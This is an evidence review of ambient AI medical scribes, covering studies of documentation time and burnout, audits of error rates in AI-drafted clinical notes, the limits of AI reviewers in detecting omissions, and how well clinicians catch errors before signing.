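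Other studies report results only for the heaviest users. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues followed 79 volunteers in Hawaii who used Abridge for three months from December 2024. Time on notes fell by 21%, or 13.6 minutes a day, but that figure covers only the 45 volunteers who used it for at least 60% of their notes.

Clinicians' impressions in the Hawaii study also differed widely from the logs. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 said they spent eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only 6 did. Yet in the logs, after-hours work fell by less than four minutes a day among the heavy users, a change that chance could explain. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that the two results cover different groups, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

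This is a reason for caution about surveys of time saved, including the one in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026). The editing data in this European study came from 1,295 clinicians, but the time savings came from 177 clinicians' own estimates. At least one author is affiliated with the scribe vendor Tandem Health.

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026) used direct observation instead of self-reports or computer logs. Observers timed nine clinicians in Singapore during 169 consultations, with and without a scribe that the hospital had built. With the scribe, documentation time fell 15%, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, but the total time spent on each patient did not change significantly.

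Pooling the studies doesn't settle how large the saving is. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, but the studies were generally of low quality and varied widely. Another meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, found a small average reduction in documentation time, with an interval that ran from a large saving to a moderate increase.

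### Why burnout improves more than the clock suggests

The UCLA trial gives the clearest evidence that saving time can't be the whole explanation for the improvement in burnout. Physicians in its DAX group saved almost no time on notes compared with the control group, yet their burnout scores improved at least as much as those of the Nabla group. The JAMA study did not measure burnout, but its senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, told Mass General Brigham that such modest time savings are unlikely to fully account for the improvements other studies have found.

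One explanation is that a scribe makes the work easier without making it much shorter. A doctor with a draft no longer has to remember the whole conversation until there is time to type. In Hawaii, clinicians' ratings of the mental demand of writing notes fell from 12.3 out of 20 to 6.6, and their ratings of how rushed they felt fell from 14.6 to 6.1. In interviews after the trial, ten Wisconsin clinicians reported feeling less stress and paying more attention to the patient. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital took the scribe away.

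In the consultations observed in Singapore, clinicians made eye contact 77.1% of the time with a scribe and 69.6% without one, which supports the point about attention. Tan and Heng also warn that EHR timestamps may not capture the actual time spent on documentation. For example, the EHR doesn't record the time a doctor spends at dinner trying to remember a patient's answers.

The other explanation is that the questionnaires exaggerate the benefit. Clinicians know whether they have a scribe, and most of those in these studies wanted one. Those who get one may give better scores because they are pleased with a new tool, and volunteers in a control group may give worse scores because they missed out. Randomization doesn't remove this problem, and low response rates can make it worse. In a pilot at Emory Healthcare, only 11% of the 557 users answered the surveys, according to Mass General Brigham's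 *ambient documentation technologies reduce physician burnout*.

Novelty alone is a less convincing explanation in Wisconsin, where Afshar and Baumann found that the effect did not change during the trial, though 24 weeks is still short. The uncontrolled studies consistently found larger effects on time, but not on burnout. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of surveyed clinicians with burnout across six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. High exhaustion fell more in the Wisconsin trial, though the two studies used different measures. In Hawaii, the number of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 47 to 40 of the 79, which was not significant.

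Scribes probably reduce exhaustion for many clinicians who want them, though unblinded surveys can't measure the reduction precisely. A hospital that adopts them may not see the same benefit. In the meta-analysis of cognitive workload, the range of effects expected in a new setting included no effect on burnout.

Measuring what a scribe adds requires a period or a group without one, so better-designed comparisons between products won't fill this gap by themselves. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) randomized 160 volunteer clinicians in a crossover trial of two scribes, a design that can show which product works better but not how much either one adds.

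### What patients notice

A UCLA study of patient experience could provide stronger evidence, but its results don't appear to be out. Its entry in a public trial registry, ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), listed no results when the researchers registered the study in January 2026. The study uses surveys that patients completed after visits to physicians in the original trial, rating whether the physician explained things clearly, listened carefully, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The researchers will compare physicians assigned either scribe with those assigned none, after adjusting for each physician's earlier scores. Because physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, many surveys in the scribe groups will probably concern visits without one, which could make a real effect hard to see.

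The evidence from patients is mixed so far. In Hawaii, the share of heavy users' patients who said the clinician had definitely listened carefully rose from 92.6% before the pilot to 93.2% during it, but a starting score that high left little room for improvement. In Singapore, 27 of 39 surveyed patients agreed that their doctor had focused on them more. The Wisconsin researchers invited 856 patients to an interview, and the 20 who took part described clinicians as more attentive and explanations as clearer, though patients who accept such an invitation may not be typical.

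### What the studies did not measure

No study here followed patients to find out whether an error in a scribe's note led to a wrong prescription, a missed test or a late diagnosis. Physicians at UCLA reported one mild event in roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe, but they could report only what they noticed, and some harms from a missing fact would take longer than two months to appear. The Wisconsin trial tracked whether patients had follow-up within two weeks, which is closer to an outcome of care but doesn't measure harm. The JAMA study relied on EHR logs and billing data, which can't show whether a note was right.

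The studies also focus on the notes that scribes produce and report little about the recordings. The Hawaii paper, citing the company, reports that Abridge keeps audio and transcripts for 30 days before deleting them. UCLA Health reports that fewer than 10% of patients declined the scribe, and Afshar and Baumann count 22 refusals in Wisconsin. Harvey and colleagues did not record refusals. None of the studies checked how much data the vendors were storing when the study ended, who had opened it, or whether the vendors had deleted it on time.

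## How often are the notes wrong, and why do published rates disagree?

Published error rates for scribes range from 1.47% to 96.5%. In one vendor's own study, doctors found invented content in 1.47% of sentences. The 96.5% is the share of notes in which an AI reviewer found at least one thing a reasonable reader would want corrected. Both rates can be right because they count different things by different standards.

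The most detailed count so far, from August 2026, found at least one well-evidenced failure in 31.3% of drafts from three commercial scribes. The visits were simulated and no clinician had corrected the drafts, so the figure measures what the software produces, not what ends up in patients' charts.

### How a draft goes wrong

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three scribes, which they call A, B and C, and catalogued the mistakes. Most of the examples here come from that catalogue.

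Speech recognition software can invent words when it has nothing to transcribe. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues reported that about 1% of transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, contained text that nobody had said, and that roughly 38% of those cases included something potentially harmful or misleading. The problem was worse in recordings with long pauses. Later tests showed that Whisper often writes a sentence when the audio contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which one version did so for 40.3% of clips, often with stock phrases common in subtitles.

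Researchers now have partial remedies. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted signals inside the same version of the model in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. This cut the hallucination rate on their own speechless recordings from 86.88% to 27.33%, with little loss of accuracy on real speech. But *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (September 2026) reports that the defect persists in the model most production systems still use, and that developers have trained newer models on Whisper's output. All these tests concern a speech model by itself. A scribe that removes silence before transcription should give the model fewer chances to invent text.

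Mishearing is a separate problem, and scribes can confuse drug names that sound alike. In the census, Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, also found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong in National Health Service records.

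Sometimes a note attributes a detail to the wrong person. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report that one draft from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, listed an anxiety medicine for the patient when the patient's spouse took it. Another draft attributed a remark about side effects to the patient when the clinician had made it. One scribe in the census recorded a cancer in the patient's mother when it was the grandmother who had the disease.

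The language model that writes the note makes mistakes of its own, even when it has an accurate transcript. Scribe A received written transcripts instead of audio, so it could not mishear anything. Yet 21.3% of its notes contained a verified failure. The language model's mistakes take several forms:

- **Reversing yes and no.** Kuhn warns that a symptom the patient denied can appear in the note as present. The census has a case of the opposite. A patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient had neither.
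- **Recording a retracted plan.** A clinician proposed a thumb splint and corrected it in the next breath to a wrist brace. Two scribes recorded the splint as the treatment given. Fox and colleagues found no category for this mistake in the published lists of scribe errors.
- **Treating a proposal as done.** One patient still had to book a heart tracing with reception, but the note said the clinic had performed it that day. Another note turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions.
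- **Filling a gap.** A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.
- **Leaving something out.** A clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the advice that followed but no diagnosis.

Kuhn points out that a language model's mistakes are harder to notice because its text is plausible and reads smoothly. For example, "Thumb spica applied" looks like something a doctor would write.

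### The August 2026 census

Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI. None of Composo's commercial products were part of the study, but the paper's call for hospitals to measure scribes more carefully suits its business. The team released its instructions to the models and all its findings, so others can repeat the count, but withheld the names of the scribe products and the full text of their notes.

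In 57 of the consultations, real British clinicians saw actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The team wrote the remaining 40, deliberately including details that scribes tend to mishandle in 30 of them. Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio. Scribe A worked from transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation in different formats. The three scribes produced 565 notes in total.

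AI models did the searching and most of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times. In each of the first 11 passes it looked for one known kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the last it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute every remaining candidate, using the full note and transcript. They were told to reject a candidate if doing so was at all defensible. Another OpenAI model settled disagreements. About one in ten findings survived, 618 in total.

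Those findings came from 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The five largest groups account for more than half of them.

| Kind of failure | Verified findings | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | A, B, C |
| Invented name or sex for the patient | 93 | 34 | A, B, C |
| Diagnosis the clinician stated, missing from the note | 53 | 22 | A |
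| "Yesterday" and the like turned into invented dates | 44 | 17 | B, C |
| Patient's account written up as a physical examination | 42 | 10 | B, C |

Two passes could report the same error, so the 618 findings represent fewer distinct errors, about 265 by one method of grouping.

In ten consultations, the note recorded an examination even though the transcript shows that none took place, for example because the consultation was by telephone. During one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section, which described the patient's rash. Another clinician reading that note would assume that someone had looked at the skin. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of the other consultations were remote, so they can't say how often this happens.

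An invented name is a less worrying failure, because a hospital's scribe often gets the patient's name and sex from the EHR, while these three scribes had no patient record. In one consultation where the name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Without invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. That figure is only a rough guess at how scribes connected to the EHR would perform, because it assumes a record would have prevented all of those errors and no others.

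The rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings and 28.3% for the American ones. It was lower still for the scenarios the team wrote, at 18.3% with planted traps and 13.5% without, so the traps didn't inflate the overall result. Scribes B and C had higher rates than Scribe A, at 40.4% and 42.3%, but the comparison isn't fair because the products received the consultations in different ways.

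Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the AI models had upheld. Fox, who had also built the system, did the first check and agreed with 20 of 21 verified findings. A clinician with no other role in the study agreed with 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 possible errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors.

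These checks support the findings, but they are small. The clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever the system flagged. If they were right, the models rejected many real errors and 31.3% is too low for these notes.

### The same errors under two standards

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their own rules had affected the result. They gave Claude Opus 5 the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, changing only the instruction. The model now had to keep any candidate, even a minor one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

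The model upheld 9.3% of these candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The lenient instruction made it easier to uphold an alleged error, so it is the harder standard for the scribe to meet.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
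| Both, with a third model settling splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction had a far larger effect than adding reviewers. The choice of model also mattered, since GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction.

The results diverge because reviewers judge the same complaints by different standards. In this sample, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, because the information was somewhere in the note and a reviewer could defend its placement. The lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%, because a careful clinician would probably move the text.

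Neither standard gives the true error rate. The strict count is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how many drafts contain an error that is hard to dispute, and the lenient count shows how many need some editing, which a hospital can expect to be nearly all of them. In its guidance, NHS England tells organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but Fox and colleagues found no standard for calculating one.

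Vendors' own evaluations vary in the same way. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues, all affiliated with the vendor they evaluated, that used 385 simulated consultations. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. Researchers at another vendor measured a hallucination rate of 35.2%, which fell to 9.1% on the same notes when they counted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. A third vendor reported that its product captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.

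Hallucination rates also depend on whether a study counts sentences or notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, a 2025 study from the vendor Tortus AI, Pimenta and colleagues had 50 doctors examine 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. Hallucinations appeared in 1.47% of the sentences. If a note had 20 sentences and the errors fell at random, about a quarter of notes would contain at least one hallucination. Much of the apparent gap between this study and the census could therefore come from counting sentences instead of notes.

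### Ontario's procurement tests

Two years before the census, Ontario, Canada, had a chance to use similar evidence when choosing scribes. The province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, wanted a list of approved vendors from which doctors could buy. It sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals from two provincial health organisations assessed the resulting notes.

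All 20 vendors that won a place on the list had submitted notes with inaccuracies, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026):

- Nine fabricated information or added to the treatment plan. Some notes included a referral for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and evaluators also found the statement "no masses found" with no basis in the recording.
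- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six had such gaps in both.

These errors barely affected the vendors' chances of approval. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points out of 530, or about 4%, and the approved vendors averaged 12 on accuracy. A vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 points. There was no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero on it and still reach the 371 points needed for approval.

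The 60% figure is the share of vendors whose scribes recorded the wrong drug at least once in two recordings, not the share of visits with that mistake. The mental health result is 85% of vendors if one miss is enough, but 30% if a vendor has to fall short in both tests. The auditor's summary chart uses the lower figure, and so does the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), an account of a meeting where the auditor presented the results.

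The tests may also have made the products look better than they are. Supply Ontario didn't ask for live demonstrations. Vendors produced the notes on their own and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. The auditor warned that vendors could have run the recordings several times.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors arose only in testing, telling reporters that this was "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to a Canadian Press story carried by CJME. No patient was involved, but procurement tests are meant to predict how a product will perform, and the province went on to approve these vendors.

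A better objection came from Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). He said the results described systems from 2024, that newer generations were better, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. AI systems can change a lot in two years, and nobody has published a repeat of Ontario's tests on the same vendors' current products. But the census shows that some 2026 scribes still record wrong drugs and invent findings, so newer models may have reduced the problem but haven't removed it.

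Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying its mandatory requirements also covered them. It agreed to set minimum scores and to consider live demonstrations. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, Canada Health Infoway's later national programme, which funded scribes for up to 10,000 primary care clinicians, included live demonstrations in its vendor testing.

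### Why audits disagree about omissions

In most audits that rely on human reviewers, omissions are the most common error. Fox and colleagues compare several:

- Biro and colleagues had trainee doctors read scripted visits aloud to two commercial scribes. Omissions made up 54% of one product's errors and 83% of the other's.
- Anderson and colleagues played 14 simulated visits to five scribes, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions.
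- Kernberg and colleagues gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4, which isn't a scribe product, and the figure was 86.3%.

In the census, omissions were only 23.1% of the verified findings. Fox and colleagues attribute much of the gap to their method, and the evidence supports them. Their strict panel upheld 24.6% of candidate fabrications but 6.1% of candidate omissions. A reviewer can check whether a dose matches the transcript, but must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The panel also dismissed an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which explained a quarter of the rejected omissions that the team rechecked.

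AI reviewers may be especially poor at finding omissions. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox's team tested whether language models could tell flawed notes from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. An audit that relies on AI models, as the census did, probably undercounts omissions.

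People also disagree about what counts as an omission, since a note is supposed to leave out most of the conversation. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, studied 45 rehabilitation sessions and found that therapists' own notes kept about one word for every 13 spoken. In a set of simulated general medical visits, it was closer to one for every 2.5. A reviewer who expects fuller notes will find many more omissions.

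The results agree better when researchers count the same thing. Taylor and colleagues asked 31 doctors at UC Davis to assess drafts from their own visits in July and August 2024. The doctors reported an omission in 18% of 356 drafts. The census found an omission in 15.4% of its notes.

The UC Davis pilot is also one of the few studies to count errors in real care. The doctors found hallucinations in 11.5% of drafts, and in 9.3% they found things said in the visit that the scribe had included or attributed wrongly. About two-thirds of the drafts got full marks. In 19 drafts (5.3%), a doctor rated an error as a serious or imminent risk to the patient if left uncorrected. These errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes.

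If the assessed drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 notes the scribe drafted during the pilot contained a risk of that kind. But the doctors were volunteers who rated severity by their own judgement, and they couldn't report a detail as missing if they had forgotten it.

Some omissions also occur because the scribe records only audio. Fox and colleagues cite a simulated study of medication histories in which adding video removed nearly all the omissions found with audio alone, so better notes may require recording more. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six products used in Canadian primary care and rated all their notes good to excellent, but the notes still had omissions. Extraneous conversation, several speakers and complicated conditions all affected accuracy.

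### Are scribes worse than people?

A hospital can't judge a scribe's error rate without knowing how often its clinicians make mistakes in their own notes. In the largest direct comparison, Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration recorded five simulated primary care visits, and 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings. Thirty raters, who didn't know who or what had written each note, scored the clinicians' notes higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

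The gap varied widely. Federal Practitioner reports that, on a 50-point scale, the clinicians averaged 43.8 for a visit about back pain and the scribes 20.3. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives scores of 42.2 and 34.8 for chest pain, and 38.4 and 32.8 for heart failure. The scribes did especially badly when a recording had background noise or the speakers wore masks. Two recordings had accented speech, one had noise and one had masks, so the test was probably harder than an average day in a quiet clinic.

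The clinicians also had the advantage of writing from a recording, outside a real clinic, with no patients waiting. In practice, a doctor may write the note hours later from memory.

AI scribes do better when their notes are compared with notes from everyday practice. In the 18 pairs of notes from *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the scribe scored higher than clinicians for thoroughness and had a higher overall average (37.06 against 34.6 out of 40), but it scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits that compared Abridge with human scribes. The notes were of similar quality for adults' visits, but Abridge's were worse for children's.

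All these scores come from versions of one questionnaire, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which may not be very reliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two ratings of the same 220 emergency notes hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.07. Small differences in score, such as the one in the 18 pairs, are therefore weak evidence, but a gap of 23.5 points is too large to dismiss for that reason.

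A vendor's study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, found hallucinations (invented content) in 31% of the AI scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits. The 20% may overstate how often doctors make things up. Hossain and colleagues point out that clinicians document things nobody said during the recording, such as what they saw or already knew. A reviewer with only the recording could mistake these for inventions.

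Doctors also leave things out. In the study of surgical ward rounds, notes written without AI missed 28.3% of the major discussion points. That figure isn't comparable with the 18% from UC Davis, which is a share of notes rather than of facts. The census included no notes written by clinicians, so it doesn't allow a comparison either.

Current evidence suggests that an unedited draft is less accurate than a note from a clinician who has time to write carefully. Compared with a hurried clinician's note, the draft may be more complete but contain more invented details. Clinicians are supposed to edit the draft before signing it, so hospitals aren't choosing between an unedited draft and a clinician's own note. Taylor Anderson, who led the study of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines the edited note that goes into the chart.

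## Does the clinician's review catch the errors?

Clinicians catch some of the errors in a scribe's draft, but the closest experiments suggest that they miss many. After the Ontario audit, ministry spokespersons stressed that doctors must review AI-generated notes by hand. Officials also said they had no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians in the province who use scribes, according to Gluckstein's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, a law firm blog post. A C.D. Howe Institute working group considered the errors manageable if buyers choose products carefully and people review the notes.

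The lack of reports is weak evidence, because doctors can't report errors they miss. Fox and colleagues found errors in nearly a third of drafts but did not measure how many of those errors a signing clinician would catch. Fairweather (2026), an independent expert on healthcare AI, writes in the comment article *Who audits the AI scribe?* that nobody routinely measures this in Britain either.

### Why checking a draft is hard

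A clinician can notice a wrong dose by reading the note, but has to remember an allergy to notice that the note leaves it out. Comparing the note with the transcript would help, but the transcript of a 15-minute visit is about 2,250 words long, which takes nine minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Physicians in the UCLA trial spent about half that time on a whole note before they had a scribe.

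Memory of the visit also fades quickly. At the University of California, Davis, doctors who assessed their own drafts did so a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the assessments came at least 21 hours after it (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). By then a doctor may have seen a dozen other patients. One clinician in the Pennsylvania pilot told Duggan and colleagues that the patient's history needed checking almost immediately, while the visit was still fresh.

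Fluent wording makes mistakes harder for both doctors and auditors to notice. Fairweather points out that the usual British audit of clinical notes checks whether an entry has a date, an author and a plan, but not whether its contents are true, so it would miss a dropped "no" in "no chest pain".

Careful checking can also use up the time a scribe saves. The study of five US academic centres found that scribes saved about 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in those eight hours, that is 48 seconds per patient, so one extra minute of checking per note would cancel the saving. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Some clinicians in the Pennsylvania pilot were happy to adjust a draft instead of starting from nothing,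 but one said that checking and correcting took at least as long as writing notes without the scribe.

AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages have a similar problem. A Dartmouth-led team analysed more than 146,000 primary care message conversations and found that the drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

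### How much clinicians edit

The UC Davis pilot has some of the most detailed figures on editing. The vendor supplied them for 960 of the 7,545 notes, nearly all from family practice and internal medicine. Doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

These figures don't show whether the doctors caught the errors. Doctors found no faults in about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed, so a careful doctor could reasonably leave many notes alone. Doctors also edited more notes than they found fault with, which suggests that many edits were about style. A doctor who changes 2% of the words may have excellent drafts or may not be reading them. The percentage of words changed is more useful for following one doctor over time, since a sudden drop could mean the doctor has stopped checking.

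The pilot also shows how hard it is to keep people checking. The researchers asked each doctor to assess 20 drafts, but the doctors assessed a median of 11, even though they had volunteered, received regular reminders, and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form.

Doctors in Britain differ as widely in how much they correct. Among 141 GPs who used a scribe, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their documentation (*Ambient AI in primary care*). Some 41% said they corrected nearly all of their documentation, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor.

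In Pennsylvania, clinicians produced about 20% more text a week with the scribe, while the share they typed themselves fell from 11.2% to 7.9%. They therefore had more text to check that they had not typed.

### How many errors clinicians miss

The best way to measure missed errors is to plant some and count how many get through. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and checked whether the physicians fixed the errors before "sending" the replies (PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*).

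For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix it adequately, according to epocrates. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, though 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

A doctor reviewing a scribe's note was in the room and may remember that the patient never mentioned an allergy, while the physicians in the experiment were answering fictitious messages. But notes are usually longer than messages, and a real clinic has more interruptions. The experiment is good evidence that doctors approve fluent drafts with mistakes in them, but it can't establish how often they miss errors in notes.

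Older evidence is more encouraging. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That supports keeping a person in the process, but a language model's inventions usually don't look out of place in a sentence the way misheard words often do.

Trust in the software can also distort a clinician's judgement, a problem researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

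When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. These figures don't apply directly to notes, because the suggestions were wrong unusually often and a mammogram can be more ambiguous than a conversation the doctor has just had. But clinicians come to trust a scribe in the same way, by seeing a run of good drafts before a bad one.

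### Can software find what clinicians miss?

Hospitals could have a second AI model compare each note with its transcript. Fox's team tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They needed notes with known flaws, but clinicians' own notes couldn't serve as an answer key because an AI audit found that all 98 it examined differed from their transcripts in some important way. The team therefore extracted the facts from each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and made 500 pairs, each with one clean note and one with a single flaw. The flaw was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in the other 202.

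Even with the clean version for comparison, the AI reviewers could reliably find only added or altered content. They did worse with only one version, which is all a hospital has. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a note was accurate and complete, they flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones. Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and letting software rewrite the prompt didn't solve the problem. Composo, Fox's employer, also tested the checker it uses in its own products, which did little better than guessing on omissions.

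The likely reason is that "Is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This replaces one vague question with many specific ones, such as whether the note records the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

The team built two checkers that work this way. One checks each fact separately, costs about $0.45 a note and identifies the missing fact. The other runs the whole check in one request for about $0.05, but returns only a score. The table compares them with the best of the general reviewers, first on the constructed notes and then on 261 notes from the census.

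| Checker | Constructed notes: omissions caught | Constructed notes: false alarms | Scribes' notes: omissions caught | Scribes' notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Each fact checked separately | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| List and check in one request | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The checker that reached 85.1% also flagged 44.2% of the notes in which the census had found nothing wrong. Some of those alarms were probably correct, since the census missed errors too. But a doctor who gets a warning on nearly every other note will soon ignore the warnings. When the team reset the threshold to cut false alarms to 5.2%, the checker caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission.

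Both checkers also did poorly when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The cheaper one caught 4 of 57 such cases and the other caught none. A doctor who reads the whole note may still find the fact, but one who looks only at the examination section won't.

Unlike software, people don't seem to miss omissions more often than wrong facts. The physicians in the message experiment caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors of either kind. In another study that Fox's team cites, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Software could therefore complement the doctor's review by searching for invented facts and, if it can name a missing fact, giving the doctor something specific to verify. All of these checks need the transcript, so they have to run before anyone deletes it.

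### What a forced confirmation would fix

The Auditor General of Ontario found that doctors had guidelines telling them to review scribe notes, but the software didn't make them confirm that they had. She recommended that Supply Ontario require vendors to add an attestation step, in which the user formally declares that they have reviewed the note. Supply Ontario agreed, but promised only to work with vendors on whether future procurements could include it. The auditor's office checks progress after two and five years, so its first follow-up is due in 2028.

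An attestation would make it harder to file an unopened note, and it would remind doctors that the draft needs reading, which some may forget after months of good drafts. If the software also logged how long the note was on screen, a hospital could spot doctors who confirm a long note within a few seconds.

The prompt wouldn't give the doctor more time, a better memory or any sign of what the note leaves out. In the message experiment, the physicians deliberately sent each reply themselves, and most of the errors still got through. Doctors already click through many prompts a day, and they could easily start clicking through this one too. A more specific prompt might work better. For example, it could show the patient's allergies and medicines beside the matching lines of the transcript, since errors about these were the largest group in the census. But this needs testing.

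Shelley Spence, the auditor general, told reporters that her own doctor had used a scribe at an appointment and that she had asked the doctor to look at the transcript afterwards, according to CJME.

### Where a signed error goes next

Once a doctor signs a note, other people treat its contents as confirmed by a clinician. One error from the census, an aspirin allergy that a scribe invented for a patient with chest pain, illustrates how far a mistake could spread. The consultation was simulated, so the rest of this example is hypothetical.

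Suppose the doctor signs a note that wrongly lists an aspirin allergy. At the next appointment, another doctor copies the patient's history into a new note. This practice is common enough that Epic's usage statistics count copied text separately. The allergy now appears in the chart twice, and a third doctor may take the second entry as confirmation of the first. Months later, the patient arrives at an emergency department with a suspected heart attack, and the staff withhold aspirin because of the recorded allergy.

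AI tools can spread the error too. Hospitals are starting to use language models to summarise charts and draft replies to patients. A model that reads the signed note has no access to the original conversation, so it cannot detect that the allergy was invented. Its summary may state the allergy more prominently than the note did and leave out context that might have made a doctor suspicious.

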